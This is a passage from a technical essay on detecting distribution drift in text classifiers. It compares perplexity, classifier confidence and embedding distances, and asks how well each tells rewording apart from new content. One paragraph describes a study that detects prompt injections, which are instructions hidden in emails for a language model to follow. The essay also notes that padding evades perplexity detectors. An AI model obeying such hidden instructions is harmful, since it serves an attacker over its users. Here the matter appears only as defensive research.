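$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\Big)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are the tokens of the text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next token equals that of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Confidence came from a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on the same texts. The two models are about the same size, at 117 and 110 million parameters.

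The argument about confidence applies unchanged to the insurer's detector, because it concerns the classifier, not the density model. The argument about density applies only to the extent that the encoder keeps the background features. GPT-2 has to predict every word, including "premium", whereas a Gaussian mixture can't respond to anything the encoder has discarded. The percentages don't apply to the insurer's detector, and neither do failures caused by predicting each token from the previous one.

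Leaving out the division by $T$ caused one such failure. With IMDB reviews as the training text and SST-2's film-review sentences as the OOD text, the AUROC fell close to 0, because a paragraph always has a lower probability than a sentence. An embedding has the same number of coordinates however long the text is, so a density over embeddings avoids this problem, though length can still affect it in other ways.

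These are some of their results, with AUROC in percent. SNLI, MNLI and RTE are datasets of sentence pairs, and the classifier judges whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other.

| Training text | OOD text | Perplexity | Confidence | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news categories | 36 other categories | 60.2 | 78.9 | – |
| Four DBpedia classes | Ten other classes | 75.4 | 88.8 | – |
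| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7 | 57.5 | +0.6 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 77.9 | 67.1 | −0.1 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9 | 85.9 | −9.3 |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6 | 78.7 | −22.6 |
| RTE | SNLI | 81.2 | 45.1 | +6.9 |
| MNLI | RTE | 68.0 | 76.5 | −8.3 |

The first two rows are semantic shifts, and confidence does better than perplexity on both. These rows have no figure for change in accuracy because every label the classifier could give is wrong. Perplexity does better on 11 of the 12 background shifts they tested, all but MNLI to RTE. Two pairs are little evidence about semantic shift, but a more controlled experiment agrees. Starting from 40 news categories, they moved ten at a time from the training set to the OOD set, and confidence responded more than perplexity did. When they attached longer and longer passages of unrelated text to film-review sentences, perplexity responded more.

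The news categories are hard to tell apart by any method. A logistic regression on word counts, trained on labelled examples of both the familiar and the unfamiliar categories, reached only 72.0%. It was meant to estimate the best achievable score, but the classifier's confidence scored higher.

### Easy to detect, hard to interpret

Perplexity easily detects both Yelp reviews and RTE pairs, but accuracy rose slightly on Yelp and fell by 22.6 points on RTE. An engineer who saw only the two alarms could not tell which classifier had lost accuracy.

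Confidence detects background shift less well than perplexity does, but it is a better guide to whether the shift reduces accuracy. Across all 12 background pairs, the correlation between AUROC and points of accuracy lost, calculated from the published results, is 0.75 for confidence and 0.29 for perplexity. The pairs share datasets, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent pairs would. But there is good reason to expect this pattern. As Arora, Huang and He point out, a well-calibrated classifier is confident about unfamiliar texts that it labels correctly, so its confidence should look normal when the drift is harmless.

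Part of the original MNLI dataset comes from five sources: fiction, government documents, the magazine Slate, telephone conversations and travel guides. Classifiers were trained on each source and tested on the other four. Across the 20 pairs, perplexity scored between 60.6% and 92.7%, while confidence scored between 45.3% and 59.2%. Accuracy changed by less than 7 points in every pair. The classifier trained on Slate was 5.3 points more accurate on government documents than on Slate.

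The change in accuracy is also an awkward measure of harm because it combines the classifier's poor fit to the new text with any difference in difficulty between the datasets. RTE may be harder than SNLI. A classifier trained on RTE scores 75.1% on it, against 67.5% for the one trained on SNLI, so training on RTE would recover only 7.6 of the 22.6 lost points. More training data would probably help, since RTE has only 2,490 training pairs, according to Uppaal and colleagues. On Yelp, accuracy went up, but a classifier trained on Yelp scores 98.2% there, 3.8 points above the one trained on film reviews. The drift score doesn't measure the change in accuracy, which a team needs when deciding whether to trust the current labels, or the gap between the current classifier and one trained on the new text, which it needs when deciding whether to retrain.

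An alarm from a density model means that a text is unusual in some feature the model can detect. Neither an alarm nor its absence establishes whether the label is right.

Some researchers prefer not to raise an alarm for background shift. *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (2021) counts a text as OOD mainly when its correct label is missing from the training set, because a classifier can accept and label the others. In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) reply that accuracy on such texts tends to drop significantly, so rejecting them is sensible where mistakes have serious consequences. Some of Arora, Huang and He's results support the first view, and others support the second. A correct label can also be useless to the insurer. "Favourable" may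 be right for a dress review, but it would still corrupt the monthly figures on customer satisfaction.

### The same split with embeddings

Chen and colleagues compared confidence and perplexity with Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances under background and semantic shifts, using embeddings from both frozen and fine-tuned RoBERTa models. For background shifts, they paired IMDB with SST-2, and a collection of tweets with Jigsaw, a set of comments for detecting toxic language. Each dataset served once as the in-distribution data and once as the shifted data. For semantic shifts, they held out classes from two news datasets and two sets of requests to dialogue systems. The table gives the average AUROC over four pairs for each kind of shift.

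| Detector | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65.5 | 77.8 |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 74.3 | 61.0 |
| Mahalanobis, frozen | 93.3 | 74.2 |
| Nearest neighbour, frozen | 92.7 | 78.7 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | 72.3 | 88.5 |
| Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned | 72.6 | 89.5 |

The first two rows repeat the earlier pattern, but the other rows support different advice. Distance on frozen embeddings beats perplexity on both kinds of shift and roughly matches confidence on semantic shift. Distance on fine-tuned embeddings beats confidence on semantic shift by more than 10 points. Arora, Huang and He suggest choosing between density and confidence based on the kind of shift expected. But when embeddings are included, confidence is not the best method for either kind of shift, and the choice is again between a frozen and a fine-tuned encoder.

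Uppaal and colleagues found a similar result on unfamiliar news categories. As they fine-tuned RoBERTa for ten epochs, the AUROC of its confidence rose from 73.9% to 84.4%, but the AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance on the same networks never fell below 92%. This is probably because distance can detect texts like the advertisement at (6, 0), which the classifier labels with high confidence.

The 93.3% for background shift overstates how well the method detects it, though. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary texts, frozen Mahalanobis distance missed under 2% of the OOD texts in the two film pairs. In the toxic-language pairs, it missed 44% when the training texts were tweets and 74% when they were Jigsaw comments. The film pairs again set long IMDB reviews against short SST-2 sentences, so length alone may explain most of the detection there.

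Chen and colleagues traced how fine-tuning damages the detection of background shift. While fine-tuning RoBERTa on SST-2, they repeatedly tested whether a simple classifier could tell from its embeddings how long a sentence was and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Accuracy on both tests declined along with the detection of IMDB reviews, while accuracy on sentiment tended to rise. Because this correlation doesn't prove causation, they also tried to protect the original features. The best method trained the final classification layer first and the rest of the network afterwards. It cut the share of missed texts under background shift from 81% to 60%, but the frozen network missed only 30%.

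Earlier work on images also found background shifts easier to detect than semantic ones. *Generalized ODIN* (2020), which Arora, Huang and He drew on for their split, found that new classes of photograph were harder to detect than sketches of familiar classes, and that sketches of new classes were the easiest. The pattern persists with larger language models. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) reports that, without fine-tuning, cosine distance on the embeddings of large language models detects texts very different from the training set almost perfectly, whatever the model's size. On texts close to the training set, only the 65-billion-parameter model was satisfactory without fine-tuning.

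### Adding two scores together

An engineer rarely knows in advance which kind of shift to expect. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the frozen and fine-tuned Mahalanobis distances, $M_{\text{fr}}$ and $M_{\text{ft}}$, in a score they call GNOME:

$$s(x) = \frac12\left(\frac{M_{\text{fr}}(x) - m_{\text{fr}}}{\sigma_{\text{fr}}} + \frac{M_{\text{ft}}(x) - m_{\text{ft}}}{\sigma_{\text{ft}}}\right)$$

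The means $m$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ come from held-out training-like texts. Suppose the insurer's held-out reviews have frozen distances of 400 ± 30 and fine-tuned distances of 800 ± 200. A dress review has a frozen distance of 520, four standard deviations above the mean, and a fine-tuned distance of 800, equal to the mean, so its combined score is 2. If the two distances vary independently, this score is 2.8 standard deviations above the mean combined score. Averaging the raw distances would put the review only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, because the fine-tuned distances vary much more.

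Again at a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary texts, these are the average percentages of OOD texts missed:

| Score | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen distance | 29.9 | 70.7 |
| Fine-tuned distance | 81.0 | 33.9 |
| GNOME | 36.9 | 36.1 |
| GNOME without normalisation | 44.0 | 33.3 |

GNOME is slightly worse than the better distance in each column and far better than the worse one, so it is a good choice for a team that can run two encoders. Running more copies of one encoder helps much less. Averaging five fine-tuned networks lowered the overall share of unfamiliar texts missed only from 57.4% to 55.4%, compared with 36.5% for GNOME. But 36.5% is still a poor result, and GNOME missed 86% on the pair trained on Jigsaw comments.

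Arora, Huang and He proposed combining density and confidence for the same reason. Li and colleagues doubt that such hybrids can help much. Confidence measures how strongly the classifier favors one label over the others, so it can be low for a familiar but ambiguous review and high for an unfamiliar one. Combining it with a distance computed from the same network still doesn't measure whether the review is unfamiliar.

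The insurer has reason to show density and confidence separately. A text with low density and high confidence is probably a dress review or something like it. A text with ordinary density and low confidence is more likely a mixed review or a question. The person reading the alarms would handle these cases differently, but couldn't tell them apart from a single combined score.

### Texts written to fool the classifier

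Researchers also build challenge datasets, which exploit the shortcuts that classifiers learn. Arora, Huang and He tested both scores on eight of these. The training text is IMDB in the first row below and MNLI in the others.

| Challenge texts | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews minimally edited to reverse the sentiment | 53.5 | 63.7 |
| Second sentence made from the first with an antonym | 4.5 | 55.3 |
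| "And true is true" added five times to the first sentence | 19.6 | 51.6 |
| "And true is true" added once to the second sentence | 42.4 | 61.7 |
| A spelling error in one word | 43.9 | 57.7 |
| Reasoning about numbers | 27.5 | 75.8 |
| Sentences generated from templates | 98.3 | 55.0 |

The 4.5% means that GPT-2 assigned the antonym pair a lower perplexity than an ordinary pair in more than 95% of comparisons. The second sentence nearly copies the first, so the model can predict most of it from the first. Adding a repeated phrase has a similar effect. Suppose a pair has 30 tokens with an average log-probability of −3.5, which is a perplexity of 33. The five copies add 20 tokens. If the four tokens of the first copy average −4 and the other 16 average −0.1, the whole text averages −2.45 and its perplexity drops to 12. The padding makes an odd text look more normal, much as the image models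 gave plain pictures high likelihoods. Arora, Huang and He warn that someone could use repetition to evade such a detector.

A density over embeddings needn't fail in this way, because it doesn't score a text higher just for having predictable tokens. If the encoder averages its token vectors, 20 padding tokens in a 50-token text move the embedding two fifths of the way towards the padding vector, where few training texts are likely to lie. None of these studies tested this prediction, though.

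The edited film reviews are a deeper problem. Annotators changed as little as possible to turn praise into complaint or the reverse, as one might change "They paid my claim promptly" to "They never paid my claim". Even the word-count classifier, which was trained on examples of the edited reviews, reached only 77.5%. It is debatable whether a drift detector should flag these reviews. The training set contains both praise and complaints, so an edited review is fairly ordinary, and 53.5% may be close to the score a detector should get. The monitored classifier can still mislabel an edited review if it has learned to rely on words that usually accompany praise and the annotator left those words in place.

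Embeddings are unlikely to help detect changes in label-relevant meaning, since Xiao and Fan's detectors were near chance at finding negative reviews even when trained only on positive ones. A detector that reacts to a single changed word would also have to ignore the many one-word changes that don't change the meaning.

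## Telling drift from rephrasing

Madaan and colleagues explain that text varies so much that it is very hard to tell whether a sentence has drifted or only rewords something familiar. The review "Claim sorted in no time, fair play to them" expresses the same opinion as many of the insurer's training reviews, but probably in words that few of them use. A detector that flags it may waste someone's time. But tuning the detector to ignore such reviews may also make it miss texts that someone ought to read.

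Rephrasing raises three separate questions: whether the distribution of texts has changed, whether their meaning has changed, and whether the classifier will mislabel them. If many customers start using "fair play" in reviews to say something they used to word differently, $p(x)$ changes, because it is a distribution over wordings, but the meaning stays the same. The classifier may still mislabel these reviews if "fair play" was missing from its training text. Rephrasing can therefore be harmful drift without any change in meaning. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* classes changes of style and of subject as background shift. Only alarms about rewordings that the classifier labels correctly are worth suppressing.

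### One review, four changes

The table gives the expected change in each of DetAIL's three embeddings, using the review "The insurer paid my claim quickly" as an example. These are predictions based on how the embeddings work, and nobody has measured the actual changes.

| New text | Averaged Word2Vec | Averaged BERT | Sentence transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The company settled my claim promptly" | Small | Small | Small |
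| "Quickly, the insurer paid my claim" | None | Small | Very small |
| "The insurer did not pay my claim quickly" | None | Small | Small or moderate |
| "The shop delivered my dress quickly" | Unreliable | Moderate | Large |

For Word2Vec, DetAIL's cleaning reduces the original to "insurer", "pay", "claim" and "quickly". The second and third texts reduce to the same four words if the stop-word list includes "did" and "not". The synonyms replace three of these words, but words used in similar contexts have similar vectors, so the average vector changes little. The same is true of "quickly" and "slowly", even though they are opposites. In the last row, the result depends on whether the model has a vector for "dress".

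BERT's vector for a word depends on the word's position and context. *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (2022) reports that a word's vectors in a sentence and its paraphrase tend to be less similar when the paraphrase moves the word. The vectors for "action" in "plans of action for the implementation" and "action plan for the implementation" have a cosine similarity of only 0.28. Averaging the word vectors over a whole sentence should cancel some of these differences.

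Contrastive training should make a sentence transformer respond as shown in the first, second and fourth rows, but its response to negation is less predictable. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with SONAR, another sentence encoder, and a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences gave 0.98, so the harmless edit moved the embedding further than the negation did.

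The negated review shouldn't cause an alarm here, even if the embedding responded strongly to negation. The insurer's training reviews include many complaints, so the review should move from the favourable cloud to the unfavourable one and get an ordinary drift score in both. Of the four new texts, only the dress review should score as unusual.

### How far rewording moves an embedding

Mahajan, Bansal and Karmaker (2023), in *The Daunting Dilemma with Sentence Encoders*, measured cosine similarities between pairs of sentences from three collections. These are their averages for Sentence-BERT:

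| Second sentence | Quora questions | Wikipedia | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Related sentence with another meaning | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Sentence on another topic | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Original with one synonym swapped in | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Original with three synonyms swapped in | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The experiments used two versions of Sentence-BERT, and it is unclear which version produced which rows, so small differences between rows mean little. The synonyms came from WordNet, a lexical database, and nobody checked whether each one suited its sentence.

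These figures clearly distinguish a change of topic from a paraphrase. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance from the original is 0.34 for a news paraphrase and 1.94 for a sentence on another topic. The off-topic sentences apparently come from the same collection as the originals, so ordinary texts in a varied collection are much further from each other than from their own paraphrases. Reviews that are all about insurance would be closer to each other than texts in a varied collection are.

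This is encouraging, but a drift score doesn't measure distance from the original. If rewording moves an embedding from $z$ to $z + \delta$, its squared Mahalanobis distance from a centre $\mu$ changes by

$$2\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) + \delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

The first term can be negative, so rewording can make a text look more typical. The second term is large when $\delta$ points in a direction where the training texts barely vary. Suppose the training reviews have a standard deviation of 1 in strength of opinion and 0.25 in style. A rewrite that moves a review from the centre by 1 in strength of opinion raises its squared distance by 1, while one that moves it by 0.75 in style raises it by 9. Most of the published evidence consists of cosine similarities, which can't distinguish these cases.

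*GSM-SEM* (2026), using the same encoder as DetAIL, found that paraphrased maths questions stayed closer to the originals than questions with altered content. In *CDAE*, Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) replaced a share of the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) in 3,000 sentences with WordNet synonyms, then checked whether the original nearest to each altered sentence was still the one it came from. With up to about 30% of the words replaced, it nearly always was. With 90% replaced, averaged BERT vectors found the right original for 46% of sentences, Sentence-BERT for 67%, and SimCSE, a contrastively trained encoder, for 84%. Ordinary rewording thus seems to leave a text near its original, which should help a nearest-neighbour detector in particular.

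Heavier paraphrasing does worsen the performance of embedding models. In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) had a language model reword the sentences in nine similarity datasets. The same model then rated the paraphrases 4.26 out of 5 for closeness in meaning, and three other models gave similar ratings. With the reworded sentences, the five tested encoders' agreement with human similarity ratings fell by 3.9 points on average, though it rose slightly on the one dataset of long passages, which averaged 461 words. In *SAGE* (2025), embedding models score at most 0.319 out of 1 for robustness to text transformations, a little below the 0.333 of a simple measure based on character edits. Both benchmarks test similarity judgements, so neither shows how many rephrased texts a density model would flag.

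A change in style or formality can move an embedding more than a change in meaning. *COSTRA 1.0* (2019) embedded sentences and their rewrites with LASER, a multilingual encoder. Formal rewrites had an average cosine similarity of 0.850 with the originals, nonstandard ones 0.851 and paraphrases 0.827. Minimal edits that substantially changed the meaning averaged 0.945. Across the types of rewrite, average cosine similarity correlated at 0.934 with average spelling similarity, so these embeddings mostly tracked how many characters had changed.

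The most direct evidence on drift scores concerns grammatical errors. In *DiFA*, Qian, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran seven existing detectors on BERT vectors. The detectors distinguished texts with grammatical errors from normal ones with AUROCs between 52% and 66%, compared with 86% to 96% for customer reviews with anomalies of meaning. Baran and colleagues tested eight detectors, which also struggled to notice randomly shuffled words in otherwise familiar text. These detectors probably wouldn't send the insurer too many alarms about bad grammar, but they would also miss a sudden run of garbled reviews.

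### Same words, different meaning

The Wikipedia column in the table above comes from PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built it to supply pairs like "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", which older paraphrase collections lacked.

Zhang and colleagues made the sentence pairs in two ways. One program swapped words or phrases of the same type within a sentence and kept the version that a language model scored as most natural. Another translated sentences into German and back. Five people then judged whether the two sentences in each pair had the same meaning, and the researchers kept the pairs on which at least four agreed. Swapping words in Wikipedia sentences changed the meaning in 88% of cases, while 95% of the back-translated sentences were paraphrases.

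Sentence-BERT's averages of 0.97 for paraphrases and 0.96 for the other pairs are practically the same. A BERT model can learn to tell the two apart, though. One trained on ordinary question pairs got 33% of the PAWS question pairs right, and adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training raised this to 85%. But that model reads both sentences together, while a density model has no original to compare the new text with.

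PAWS is also a poor test of drift detection by itself. Both sentences about flights would be ordinary on a travel site, so a detector that flagged either one would be wrong. The dataset does show that closeness in embedding space is weak evidence of equal meaning. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) similarly found that no cosine threshold cleanly separated valid single-word synonym swaps from invalid ones. Using an embedding to confirm that a rewrite is harmless therefore risks approving one that reverses the meaning.

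Further training may reduce that risk. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes a sentence transformer trained to push negated sentences away from correct paraphrases. Such a model would help someone compare a suspicious review with a known original, but it might not improve a drift score, since the insurer already receives both praise and complaints.

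### Clean prompts as a test of harmless variation

*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) appears to provide the missing data, a large set of harmless pairs with drift scores. Its method is meant to detect prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in an email or other text for a language model to follow. The drift score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a prompt and its clean counterpart. Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues fit a two-component Gaussian mixture to these scores and place the threshold between the components. Depending on the encoder, the method flagged between 1.7% and 5.5% of pairs in which both prompts were clean.

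Those percentages aren't false-alarm rates for rephrasing. Sekar and colleagues generated about 86,000 clean pairs with a language model, but they don't state that the second prompt rewords the first or report checking that the two mean the same. They also trained each encoder to treat clean pairs as similar and pairs with an injected prompt as dissimilar, so low scores on held-out clean pairs partly reflect that training. An off-the-shelf encoder could give quite different scores.

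Some of the supposedly harmful changes are cosmetic, too. In one published example, the clean version removes fake markup from an email but keeps its request to send a confirmation to a particular address. The encoder's training label for that pair was still "not similar". The Sentence-BERT results are also inconsistent. The detector reportedly caught at least 86.2% of the injections in every category but 81.8% overall, which is impossible if both figures describe the same test set.

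### Making the score ignore rewording

An obvious remedy is to paraphrase every training review several times and fit the density model to all the versions. If the paraphrases scatter around their original with covariance $P$, a Gaussian fitted to them has covariance

$$\Sigma_{\text{new}} = \Sigma + P$$

so it tolerates more variation in the directions in which paraphrases differ. The danger is that new subjects may lie in those directions as well. In the earlier picture where insurance reviews have a standard deviation of 0.25 on the vertical axis, a dress review at (2, 1) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 16. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 6. If the paraphrases add a variance of 0.25 on that axis, the distance falls to 3.2 and the dress review passes.

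Language models also have their own writing styles. A density model fitted to their paraphrases will rate those styles as normal, so the insurer might not notice when people start submitting reviews that a language model wrote. If the insurer sets the threshold on held-out reviews, it also has to keep paraphrases of those reviews out of the training set.

Heydari and colleagues change the embedding instead. They train a small network on top of frozen BERT to give a sentence and a damaged copy similar 128-dimensional codes. They make the copy by replacing, deleting or masking 70% of the sentence's content words. When synonyms replaced 90% of the content words, the codes still identified the right original about 90% of the time, compared with 84% for SimCSE. But deleting three of the four content words from "The insurer paid my claim quickly" could leave "The my claim", and the training rewards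 the network for treating the two as equivalent. The network therefore learns to match sentences without words that a drift detector needs. Heydari and colleagues didn't test the codes for other uses, and they call the effect on such tasks an open question.

A different approach keeps the encoder and compares two densities. One fits $p_{\text{gen}}$ to embeddings of general text, from many subjects and styles, and uses

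$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{gen}}(f(x)) - \log p_{\text{train}}(f(x))$$

The hope is that odd wording lowers both terms equally, while a new subject lowers only the training density. Suppose these are the log-densities:

| Text | Training density | General density | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary insurance review | 500 | 450 | −50 |
| Insurance review in slang | 492 | 442 | −50 |
| Dress review | 480 | 450 | −30 |
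| Computer code pasted into the form | 400 | 350 | −50 |

The slang no longer matters and the dress review stands out, but the computer code also goes undetected because it is equally unusual in both collections. The method can miss any input that is unusual in both, such as garbled text or a new kind of spam. The closest test described so far is Podolskiy and colleagues' likelihood ratio, which did worse than Mahalanobis distance but used neither embeddings nor general text.

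One could also try to separate style from content by subtracting one embedding from the other in verified paraphrase pairs, finding the few directions in which these differences are largest, and removing those directions. The resulting embedding depends less on wording. This is an extreme version of fitting the density to paraphrases, since it amounts to giving the same directions infinite variance. It hides any drift in style, including a change in wording that makes the classifier fail. The insurer would lose less information by computing one score from the removed directions and another from the rest. A high style score with an ordinary content score would suggest rewording, and someone could check a few such reviews to see whether the labels are still right.

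The last remedy uses the classifier's output instead of density. When a review is flagged, a language model writes ten paraphrases, a person confirms that they mean the same, and the classifier labels them all. True paraphrases share one correct label, so if the classifier labels seven favourable and three unfavourable, at least three labels are wrong. This is the only one of these methods that gives direct evidence of classifier errors. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the labels are right, because all ten can be wrong. The classifier might label all ten versions of a dress review favourable, and it might do the same with ten versions of DetAIL's sentence about parents and sleep. If the insurer cancelled every alarm on which the labels agreed, it would cancel many correct alarms. Using disagreement to decide which alarms to read first seems safer.

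### What DetAIL's explanations can diagnose

Madaan and colleagues show an engineer why a text might have drifted and leave the judgement to that person, rather than applying any of these remedies.

Their word masking, which hides each word in turn and scores the sentence again, has an added problem when used to detect rewording, because hiding a word removes its meaning and also damages the sentence. Without "least", the worked example reads "your parents are at partly to blame", so the steep fall in its similarity score may be due to the broken grammar. Swapping in a synonym would be a better test. If the score stayed low after replacing "parents" with "mother and father", the content would more likely be the cause, but if replacing a slang phrase with plain English brought the score back to normal, the cause would more likely be the wording.

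DetAIL's other explanations compare grammar. A program labels each word with its part of speech, groups words into noun phrases, and records the two labels before and after each verb as a pattern. The example sentence, which partly blames parents for a bad night's sleep, has four patterns, with likelihoods of 16.2%, 3.7%, 1.4% and 0.4% in the insurance reviews. An ordinary sentence could also easily contain a rare pattern. If patterns as rare as the 0.4% one made up a fifth of all patterns in the training text, 59% of sentences with four independent patterns would contain at least one of these rare patterns.

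Another 480 rules cover the order of six parts of speech. Madaan and colleagues list five that this sentence follows and that are uncommon in the training text. One requires a determiner, adjective, pronoun, noun, adverb and verb, in that order, and the sentence matches it with "a", "good", "it", "parents", "partly" and "blame". The rules evidently allow other words in between, so long sentences will match more of them than short ones.

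DetAIL also labels names, dates and similar expressions, and compares their grammatical roles. It treats "a good night's" as an expression of time that acts as a determiner, whereas expressions of time in the insurance reviews are mostly objects of prepositions or numerical modifiers. But a customer can change the role without changing the meaning, by writing "They paid after three weeks' delay" instead of "They paid after a delay of three weeks". Similarly, changing "The insurer paid my claim" to "My claim was paid by the insurer" raises the share of passive sentences, which DetAIL also measures.

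These statistics therefore respond to rephrasing by design. They can still help when computed over a whole month of text and combined with the drift scores. If the grammar has changed but the drift scores from an embedding that follows meaning have not, customers are probably writing differently about the same things. The reverse suggests a new subject in a familiar style. DetAIL found that film reviews and Yelp reviews have very similar sentence structures, so grammar alone may not reveal a change of source.

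### Scoring individual words

Recent detectors try to find the strange words directly. TokenCore, an early example, stores the BERT vectors of words in normal texts and scores each new word by its distance to the nearest stored ones. *SIM* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in TokenCore's approach. An anomaly in only a few dimensions barely affects a distance computed over all of them, and BERT tends to give a misspelt word almost the same vector as a normal word.

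Qian and colleagues' DiFA gives each word two scores. For the surface score, it computes 16 numbers for the word, including its length, its share of digits, and how its vector relates to those of its neighbours, and measures their Mahalanobis distance from the average for normal words. For the semantic score, a network compresses the words' BERT vectors and a decoder reconstructs them. A second decoder is trained to imitate the first on normal text. The semantic score is the reconstruction error plus the disagreement between the two decoders.

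To put the two scores on one scale, DiFA counts how many of the $R$ normal words score at least as high as the new one. If there are $N$ of them, the evidence is

$$e = -\log\frac{1+N}{1+R}$$

apart from a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. With 9,999 normal words of which nine score as high, the evidence is 6.9, whether the score came from spelling or from meaning. A small network, trained on artificial anomalies, then decides how to weigh the two.

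The table gives AUROC in percent for finding the anomalous words:

| Dataset | TokenCore | Surface score | Semantic score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 67.9 | 95.0 | 98.6 | 99.2 |
| Reviews | 82.7 | 78.9 | 90.8 | 89.1 |
| Grammar | 63.7 | 94.4 | 57.5 | 87.4 |

Separate surface and semantic scores are more useful than the combined score for telling drift from rephrasing. If a customer types "recieve" in an ordinary complaint, the word should get a high surface score and a normal semantic score. But the separation isn't complete. Qian and colleagues' example of a semantic anomaly in a review is "Tastless", which is also a spelling mistake. Individual words are rarely anomalous, so false alarms are common even with a high AUROC. On the grammar data, averaged over detection rates, only about 12% of the words that the combined score flags are real errors.

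None of these datasets contains correct, harmless rewording. They also focus on strange words, but a paraphrase can be unusual as a whole even if every word in it is normal.

### A paired test

No published study appears to have measured how much verified paraphrases raise the scores of a density model over sentence embeddings, compared with new content of the same length. Such an experiment would require fairly few resources.

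The test would start with about 1,000 held-out insurance reviews. A language model would paraphrase each one, and human raters would discard any version that changed the meaning. Automatic checks are less reliable here. In Frank and Afli's tests, the correlation between language models' similarity ratings and human ratings was more than 80% for sentences under ten words, but about 64% for texts of 20 words or more. Zhang and colleagues report that each human judgement took 24 seconds for single sentences. At that rate, five judgements per pair would take about 33 hours, and reviews would take longer. Some paraphrases should keep most of the original words, like those in PAWS, and others should keep as few as possible, like those in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021).

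Each original would also get a partner with new content, such as a dress review, that has the same word count and sentiment. The language model that paraphrases the originals has to paraphrase these partners too. Otherwise the detector could appear to separate rewording from new content when it is only responding to the language model's style.

For each original $o$, paraphrase $r$ and new text $n$, one would compare the shifts

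$$\Delta_r = s(r) - s(o), \qquad \Delta_n = s(n) - s(o)$$

If the detector ignores rewording, $\Delta_r$ will be close to zero on average and $\Delta_n$ will be large. The AUROC between the paraphrases and the paraphrased new texts would measure how well the score separates harmless rewording from new content. Running the classifier on every text and comparing its predictions with the raters' correct labels would show whether the paraphrases with the highest scores are also the ones it misclassifies.

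A thousand reviews would be enough to detect a modest effect. Suppose the threshold flags 50 originals and 80 paraphrases, including 30 pairs in which it flags both. It then flags only the paraphrase in 50 pairs and only the original in 20. If rewording made no difference, those 70 pairs would split about evenly, and a gap of 30 would be more than three and a half standard deviations from zero. The insurer would know that rewording raises its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 8%. It could then run the same test on each remedy to see whether the remedy lowers the 8% rate without missing more dress reviews.

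## Comparing batches of texts with the training set

If insurance customers gradually change how they word complaints in their reviews, the drift score of any single review may hardly move, but the average over a few hundred reviews can still reveal the change. Suppose the drift scores of ordinary reviews are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and drift raises the mean by 0.2. A threshold that flags 5% of ordinary reviews flags only 7.4% of drifted ones, and the AUROC is 55.6%. But the average score of 400 independent reviews has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$, so the shift is four standard errors. A gap that large occurs by chance in about one in 16,000 batches. Counting flagged reviews is less sensitive, because the expected count rises from 20 to about 30, which is only 2.2 standard deviations.

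Real reviews are rarely independent, because one storm can bring in dozens of similar complaints about late payouts. If the 400 reviews come in 40 groups of ten and scores within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 9 \times 0.3} = 1.92$. The same shift is then only about two standard errors.

Repeated testing makes this worse. A team that tests once a day with a limit of 0.2 should expect one false alarm in about 43 years if the reviews are independent, but about 14 a year if the reviews come in groups as above.

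Averaging drift scores also misses some kinds of drift. In the two-dimensional picture with round clouds at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), the clouds are mirror images, so a month of only favourable reviews has the same distribution of drift scores as the training reviews. One has to compare the embeddings themselves to detect that the complaints have disappeared.

### One coordinate at a time

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of numbers. For coordinate $j$ of the embedding, let $F_j(t)$ be the share of training texts whose value is at most $t$, and $G_j(t)$ the same share for production texts. The test uses the largest gap between them:

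$$D_j = \max_t \,\lvert F_j(t) - G_j(t)\rvert$$

In the month without complaints, half the training reviews have a horizontal coordinate below 0, but only 2.3% of the production reviews do. The largest gap is therefore 0.477. On the vertical axis, the two sets have the same distribution, so the gap is close to zero.

With 1,000 texts in each set, $D_j$ exceeds 0.061 by chance in 5% of comparisons. Testing 32 independent coordinates at this limit would produce at least one false alarm 81% of the time. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the limit to 0.085 for 32 coordinates and 0.102 for 768. If the coordinates are normally distributed, the smallest shift that reaches the limit grows from 0.15 standard deviations for a single test to 0.21 for 32 tests and 0.26 for 768.

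Testing each coordinate separately can't detect a change in how coordinates vary together. If two coordinates with a correlation of 0.9 become independent, but each keeps its mean and variance, every $D_j$ stays near zero.

### All coordinates at once

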